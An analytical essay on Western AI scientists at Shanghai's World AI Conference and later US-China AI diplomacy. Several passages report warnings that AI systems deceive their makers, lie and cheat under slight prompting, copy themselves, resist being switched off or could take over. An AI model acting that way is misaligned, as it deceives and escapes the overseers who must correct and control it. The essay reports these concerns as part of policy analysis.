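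- Countries should agree on red lines for AI behaviour that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.
- Researchers should develop AI that is safe by design, which Bengio had also asked for at WAIC in 2024.

Little of this was new. Participants at the Beijing meeting in March 2024 had already proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without permission, seeks power, deceives its makers or helps people build weapons of mass destruction. Participants at the Venice meeting that September had asked for safety assurance and verification research.

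The first statement, in 2023, warned of a serious risk that "future AI systems may escape human control altogether", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The Shanghai signatories went further, writing that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. They still treated escape as a future risk, but based their forecast on observed deception. Gu (2025), in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制*, contrasts the broad Beijing statement, which covered defining, assessing and governing risks, with the Shanghai statement's narrower focus on keeping advanced AI aligned with human values and under control.

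That evidence makes the first demand harder to meet. If a model can deceive its makers, it may behave well during a test and differently after release, so a good result proves less. Compliance with the red lines is also hard to verify. Testers can put a model in a sealed computer and see whether it can copy itself, but they can't easily establish that it will never deceive anyone. Research on safe design would avoid the problem if it succeeded, which makes it the most important of the three demands, but also the one with the least certain result.

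IDAIS changed its emphasis at its next meeting. The London Declaration of 2026 concentrates on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and mentions loss of control among the challenges still ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). It warns that people with minimal technical skill could have some of states' cyberattack abilities within a year. Bengio, Russell and Yao signed it. They still worried about loss of control, but now asked governments to start with the danger that Graylin thought China would discuss.

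In an interview at WAIC, Russell, who also sat on the main forum's panel, criticised the "arms race mentality" of developers who all want to be first to build superintelligent machines. *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First* (Jin, 2025) quotes him as saying that systems people can control and trust are "the only technology that has value". If he is right, developers gain nothing by being first to build AI they can't control. But this won't persuade a developer who expects to keep control, and Russell's remarks don't explain how to get every developer to slow down together.

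Bengio also gave a keynote at the main forum. Concordia AI records that AI safety featured prominently in it but doesn't summarise his argument. The Consensus he signed is a better guide to what he wanted that week. He had joined the IDAIS meeting remotely, so he probably addressed WAIC by video as well.

### Schmidt, Shum and the Kissinger model

Eric Schmidt made the most direct appeal for cooperation between the United States and China, in a conversation with Harry Shum at the opening. The fullest account is *【2025WAIC】施密特与沈向洋议AI* (Li, 2025), written for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. *Cooperation on AI hailed at WAIC* (Fan, 2025) repeats much of that account in English, so the two are not independent sources.

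The conversation was about who should set limits on AI, and how, while clear rules are missing. According to both reports, the answer was that countries must first agree on values and then set the limits together. Schmidt wanted the two governments to discuss whether AI should be allowed to control weapons, copy itself or learn on its own. Concordia AI adds that he proposed red lines, personnel exchanges and work on non-proliferation (keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands). Shum asked for joint basic research and regular talks on specific topics to build trust.

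Governments can require a person to approve every use of a weapon, though each would struggle to check the other's compliance. Testers can look for self-replication. Autonomous learning is the hardest of the three subjects to forbid, because developers want systems that get better faster by improving themselves, and that same ability makes the systems dangerous. Zheng Nanning had made that risk a theme of his speech at the same forum.

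Schmidt saw a technical obstacle as well as a diplomatic one. He said that no method yet exists to make AI follow the rules, and he cited an American study in which models lied and cheated after only slight prompting. Tang (2025) reports in *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* that his ideal was AI that "never learns to do bad things" in the first place. This position was close to Hinton's and to the third demand of the Consensus. Without a method to make AI follow rules, governments could agree to a red line today but could not guarantee that their own systems would comply.

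Schmidt was more cautious about open source than LeCun had been in 2023. As head of Google he had promoted the open Android system for phones, and he still thought openness speeds up progress. But he shared the worry that safeguards can be removed from open models, and thought closed models were easier to control. He noted that most of China's leading models were open, unlike America's. Non-proliferation would therefore be a greater burden on Chinese companies, which would have to stop publishing their most capable models if those became dangerous.

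Schmidt's model for an agreement was Henry Kissinger, the American statesman who negotiated the opening to China in the early 1970s and later wrote a book on AI with Schmidt and Craig Mundie. Schmidt quoted him as saying that two sides with a common goal can reach an agreement, and pointed out that the United States and China had built their relations from nothing. Distrust was at least as deep then, so the precedent is encouraging in that respect. But the two countries shared an adversary in the Soviet Union, and neither had to slow down in a technology it hoped to lead. Kissinger also spoke for a president. Graylin and colleagues write that people at WAIC 2026 repeatedly told Graylin that AI diplomacy lacked a figure like Kissinger with standing on both sides.

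Schmidt had given American readers a tougher version of his views in March 2025, when he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper recommends a strategy of deterrence, non-proliferation and competitiveness. It argues that a country which tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. It also urges the United States to make more of its own AI chips and track where advanced chips go.

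Both the paper and the Shanghai conversation cover non-proliferation, and the two positions are compatible, since Kissinger's generation combined arms talks with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks even signed the Shanghai Consensus that same week. The reports of the Shanghai conversation include Schmidt's case for talking to the United States. They don't mention America's need to compete or the threats of sabotage that, in his paper, give both countries a reason to hold back. These reports are condensed, so he may have said more.

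## How did the Chinese organisers present these appearances, and what followed?

The organisers and Chinese state media reported the Western speakers fairly accurately where their accounts can be checked against others, but they differed in what they left out.

### Musk and Schmidt in the official versions

In a report on the 2023 opening, the reporter She of the news site Huanqiu included Musk's argument about computing power but not his warning or his call for oversight. The China Daily reporter He included the warning and the call for oversight, along with Musk's praise of Chinese talent. Both outlets are state-run, so an editor's choice explains the difference better than an official ban. Readership may also matter, because Huanqiu's report was in Chinese, while China Daily publishes in English for foreigners, who might have noticed if Musk's best-known opinion about AI was missing. One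 pair of articles can't settle that. Huanqiu was clearly allowed to cover safety, because the same report includes LeCun's claim that only open source can make AI platforms safe.

On 1 August, the organisers published their own account of Schmidt's conversation with Shum through Xinhua-AsiaNet, a press-release service (WAIC, 2025). The release includes his worries about self-replication, open models and the lack of enforceable safeguards, but leaves out the red lines, personnel exchanges and non-proliferation work that Concordia AI recorded. Red lines and non-proliferation would require Chinese developers to hold something back, whereas in the release Schmidt prefers dialogue to a halt in development and advises against giving up openness.

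The organisers left out personnel exchanges, which would demand very little of China, so they do not seem to have cut only what would burden the country. They did not invent the emphasis on dialogue. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, also reports Schmidt arguing that simply shutting down an AI system that copies itself is the wrong response.

The Shanghai government left out much more. The text of its *How can China and the US shape the future of AI together* (2025) keeps only Schmidt's optimism about "building trust from the ground up" and Shum's remarks on the importance of dialogue. Two days later, the city's *What can we learn from AI empowerment* (2025) placed pictures of Hinton and Bengio under a few lines about AI reshaping development and the value of an international network. Neither text mentions any risk.

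In September the same website did put a Turing Award winner's opinion about AI risk in a headline. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) covers a speech at another Shanghai conference by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), who said that people who benefit from the fear were stoking it. Someone who read only these pages would think Hinton and Bengio had come to promote AI, but three short pages on a promotional website are weak evidence of a policy.

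### Hinton's meetings with officials

Two days before the 2025 conference opened, Hinton, Schmidt, Mundie and Andrew Yao met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary. In the Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs translates at length, Chen called AI a key industry for Shanghai and said the city balanced development with safety. The guests praised the city's progress, then added that AI brought challenges as well as opportunities and that development and safety were equally critical. The Shanghai Municipal Government's shorter English version introduces Hinton by his two prizes and omits the guests' remark about safety, so only Chen uses the word "safe".

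Both versions attribute the remarks to the four guests collectively, so readers cannot tell whether Hinton himself praised the city's "industrial ecosystem" or another guest did.

The readout of the meeting with Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, does report Hinton's own views. In Concordia AI's translation, he said that AI "must remain under human control" and called it a promising area for global cooperation. Neither readout names a specific risk, though the phrase about human control does point towards loss of control. But the government used the same formula itself. Li Qiang had told the opening ceremony that humanity should control AI however the technology evolves. The readout therefore doesn't show whether officials heard anything new from Hinton, such as how an AI system might talk its operators out of switching it off.

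Hinton's warning was reported openly in China. Jin and Qian's article for Yicai had it in the headline, and Geopolitechs reported that his speech and slides spread quickly through Chinese AI groups on the messaging service WeChat. The omission therefore mostly reflects how officials write readouts, which are meant to show that an important guest came and agreed with the host.

### What the organisers meant by cooperation

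A few ideas recur in the Chinese coverage. It highlights the guests' prizes and their large numbers. Pandaily's *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports a "record" 1,200 delegates, although the city had claimed more for 2023. The coverage also presents Shanghai as the place where the world meets. She called WAIC a stage for connecting the world's wisdom and making China's voice heard. Other recurring ideas are that development and safety belong together and that cooperation is the answer to monopoly. Concordia AI reports that the science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies among the major challenges of AI at a ministerial meeting during WAIC 2025.

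The organisers' formal documents take the same approach. The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 puts the promotion of AI first and its safety second, with the United Nations as the main channel for governance. In the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, safety governance is the tenth of thirteen points. The plan calls for risk assessments, systems for testing models, shared information about threats and more research into how models reach their answers. It also calls for countries to recognise one another's safety-testing platforms, which is close to what Meserole and Qiao had requested at the 2024 forum.

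The plan contains no red lines. The Shanghai Consensus had called for them in the same city only the evening before, too late to change a finished text. Concordia AI doubted the plan's practical effect because it came out under WAIC's name instead of the central government's and assigned the work to no particular body. The safety plenary produced something more specific, a revised set of voluntary commitments backed by 22 Chinese companies, five more than before. The companies now also promised to join international safety dialogues, though Concordia AI found their accounts of what they actually do rather generic.

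The White House had published its own AI plan three days before the Chinese one. Geopolitechs found common ground between them on innovation, infrastructure and open ecosystems. However, the American plan called for American leadership in setting global standards, while the Chinese drafters gave the UN the central role and promised help to developing countries. They also wanted to "reduce and eliminate technological barriers", a phrase that would cover the American chip controls. When Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same ceremony, the contrast with Washington was obvious. His proposal need not have been a reply to the American plan, since three days is too little time to design an international organisation.

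WAICO was to promote joint innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, and coordinate governance. The organisers and their guests meant different things by "cooperation". Hinton wanted countries to cooperate on making AI benevolent and expected them to go on competing to make it smarter. In the organisers' documents, cooperation mostly means spreading the technology through open models, training, data and computing power. The organisers could still quote Hinton's plea for cooperation accurately in support of their own.

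The same difference exists outside China. When the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, most of the non-government groups that made submissions ranked safety first, while governments put capacity building first, according to Graylin and colleagues.

### Prestige and access

Business Insider's *Elon Musk praises China's AI developments at state-backed conference* (2023) supplies most of the material for the complaint that famous guests lend prestige to a state project. Chinese ministries hosted the event, and its sponsors included Huawei and SenseTime, both under American sanctions. Amazon Web Services, IBM and Microsoft had been partners in 2019, but by 2023 the chipmaker Qualcomm was the only American sponsor. With so few American companies left, a video from the head of Tesla presumably mattered more to the hosts. Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican presidential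 candidate, accused Musk of "kowtowing" to the Chinese Communist Party in return for favourable treatment of his business, though he was objecting to Musk's remarks on a trip to China some weeks earlier, not to the WAIC speech.

That charge doesn't apply to Hinton, who wasn't selling cars. A similar criticism of him would be that his presence made a trade fair and a diplomatic campaign look like a safety conference. The sceptical case that Graylin sets out in the report by Graylin and colleagues comes closest, arguing that foreigners who cooperate with China's safety agenda may legitimise content controls that the United States opposes. But Graylin was writing about governments and Ramaswamy about a businessman, and neither criticised the scientists for going.

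Hinton has made the case for access himself. In September 2025 he told the Financial Times that many Chinese officials had a deeper understanding of AI's existential risks, and cited his invitations to Shanghai as evidence, according to Chang and Hsiao in *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance*. That December, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he told Zhao (2025) that China's leaders were "far more likely" to understand the threat because many of them are engineers.

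Hinton certainly had access to Chinese officials. Geopolitechs describes him filling his own schedule in Shanghai and coming to his public dialogue with Zhou Bowen from a high-level closed-door meeting. The meetings are weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, because the officials he met had chosen to invite a man famous for one warning, and hosts are usually polite. An engineering degree helps a minister follow the argument that an AI system will want to keep itself running, but it doesn't make the minister willing to slow AI development.

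Hinton told Zhao that a government that controls AI "finds it very easy to suppress political dissent", and that this was true of both the United States and China. The Chinese media company that Zhao chairs published the remark, at least in English.

By then Hinton had moved away from the official formula, "under human control". He told Zhao that a much more intelligent AI will be able to take over if it wants to, so the task is to make it not want to, just as a mother doesn't want to stop caring for her baby. Humans are the babies in this analogy, which he had adopted only a few months earlier, and such an AI would not be under human control in any ordinary sense. A Chinese leader who repeats the official phrase may therefore share Hinton's concern about the danger but is hardly endorsing his remedy.

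Both cases can be right, since the organisers got the photographs they wanted and Hinton also got his meetings. The effect of the meetings is harder to establish, and the events of 2026 are the best place to look for it.

### WAICO and Xi's speech

On 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) names China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia among them. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Graylin and colleagues point out that no major Western democracy signed. The conference had hosted distinguished guests from the United States, Canada, Britain and France over two years, but none of those governments joined.

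China Economic Review described the new body, WAICO, as part of a push to shape governance "outside the United Nations system", which is awkward for organisers who had kept praising the UN's central role. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, still attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023.

In the report written with colleagues, Graylin offers two readings. In the competitive reading, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the complementary reading, WAICO's programme of training and access to computing closely matches a fund Guterres has proposed, and the two could be joined. Graylin thinks the first reading is right about China's intent and the second about WAICO's substance. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium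 China also saw a bid to compete with the United States, and wanted a broader range of countries to join before believing it had real support.

Hinton's keynote cannot have caused any of this, because Li proposed WAICO at the same conference's opening ceremony. WAICO also does not look much like the community of safety institutes that Hinton asked for. Its founding agreement includes safety among its aims, but Xi's accompanying pledges were 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, centres for applying AI and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

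Xi's language on control is more likely to reflect the Western speakers' influence. Xi (2026), in *Full text*, asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and later in the speech spoke of forestalling loss of control. Bengio had asked for early-warning mechanisms at WAIC in 2024. Paul Triolo heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's comments "could have been written by me".

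The researcher would probably not have written the rest. Xi made four points, with openness first and security second. The passage on security ends with a call to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", evidently a reference to American restrictions. Vaid's report for DW, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026), led with another of Xi's themes, that no single country should dominate AI.

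Several explanations for the passage on control don't involve foreign visitors. Li Qiang had called human control a red line in January 2024, eighteen months before Hinton came to Shanghai. Zheng Nanning, who warned WAIC in 2025 about AI systems that train themselves, had briefed the Politburo that April. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati noted that Xi had already raised loss of control at a Politburo session in January 2026, in a discussion of future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group argued that officials saw the dangers as distant while Chinese models lagged, but that a country near the frontier that wants to lead has to address what worries everyone else. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

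Hinton and Bengio may still have helped by repeating, with the authority of Turing Award winners, what Chinese scientists were telling their own leaders. Neither the speech nor the readouts show that they did. Bengio spoke at WAIC again in 2026, by video, and the conference's most powerful speaker was now giving a version of the warning himself.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Schmidt mainly asked for the US and Chinese governments to talk. They had tried in May 2024, but that round produced no joint statement or projects, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing two years later, China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May 2026 that he and Xi had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

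The first session took place in September as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two sides agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue because Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese government kept "AI" in an otherwise almost identical statement (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so the commitment rests on two parallel announcements.

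The agenda for the next round of US-China AI talks, due in November, resembled that of a WAIC panel. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the planned AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

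The idea of an incident channel has a forerunner at WAIC. On the sidelines of the 2025 conference, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and groups from Oxford and Tsinghua held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. At WAIC a year later, Graylin heard a proposal for a common way to classify AI incidents, report them and decide which are serious. The proposal was modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Graylin and colleagues value because the two sides expected to remain adversaries.

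The resemblance is close, and the institutions involved do advise governments. But outsiders can't trace an idea from the 2025 workshop to government negotiations, because the workshop met under the Chatham House rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what. The officials gave their own reasons. After the Beijing summit, Bessent said the purpose was to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). His concern was criminals and terrorists, rather than the takeover Hinton worries about. By September both governments also had the attack on Hugging Face to consider.

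In December 2025 Hinton told Zhao that Trump was "impossible to collaborate with", and suggested that China, some European countries and perhaps Singapore and South Korea start joint research without the United States. Trump agreed to talks five months later, but neither the United States nor China has announced any joint research.
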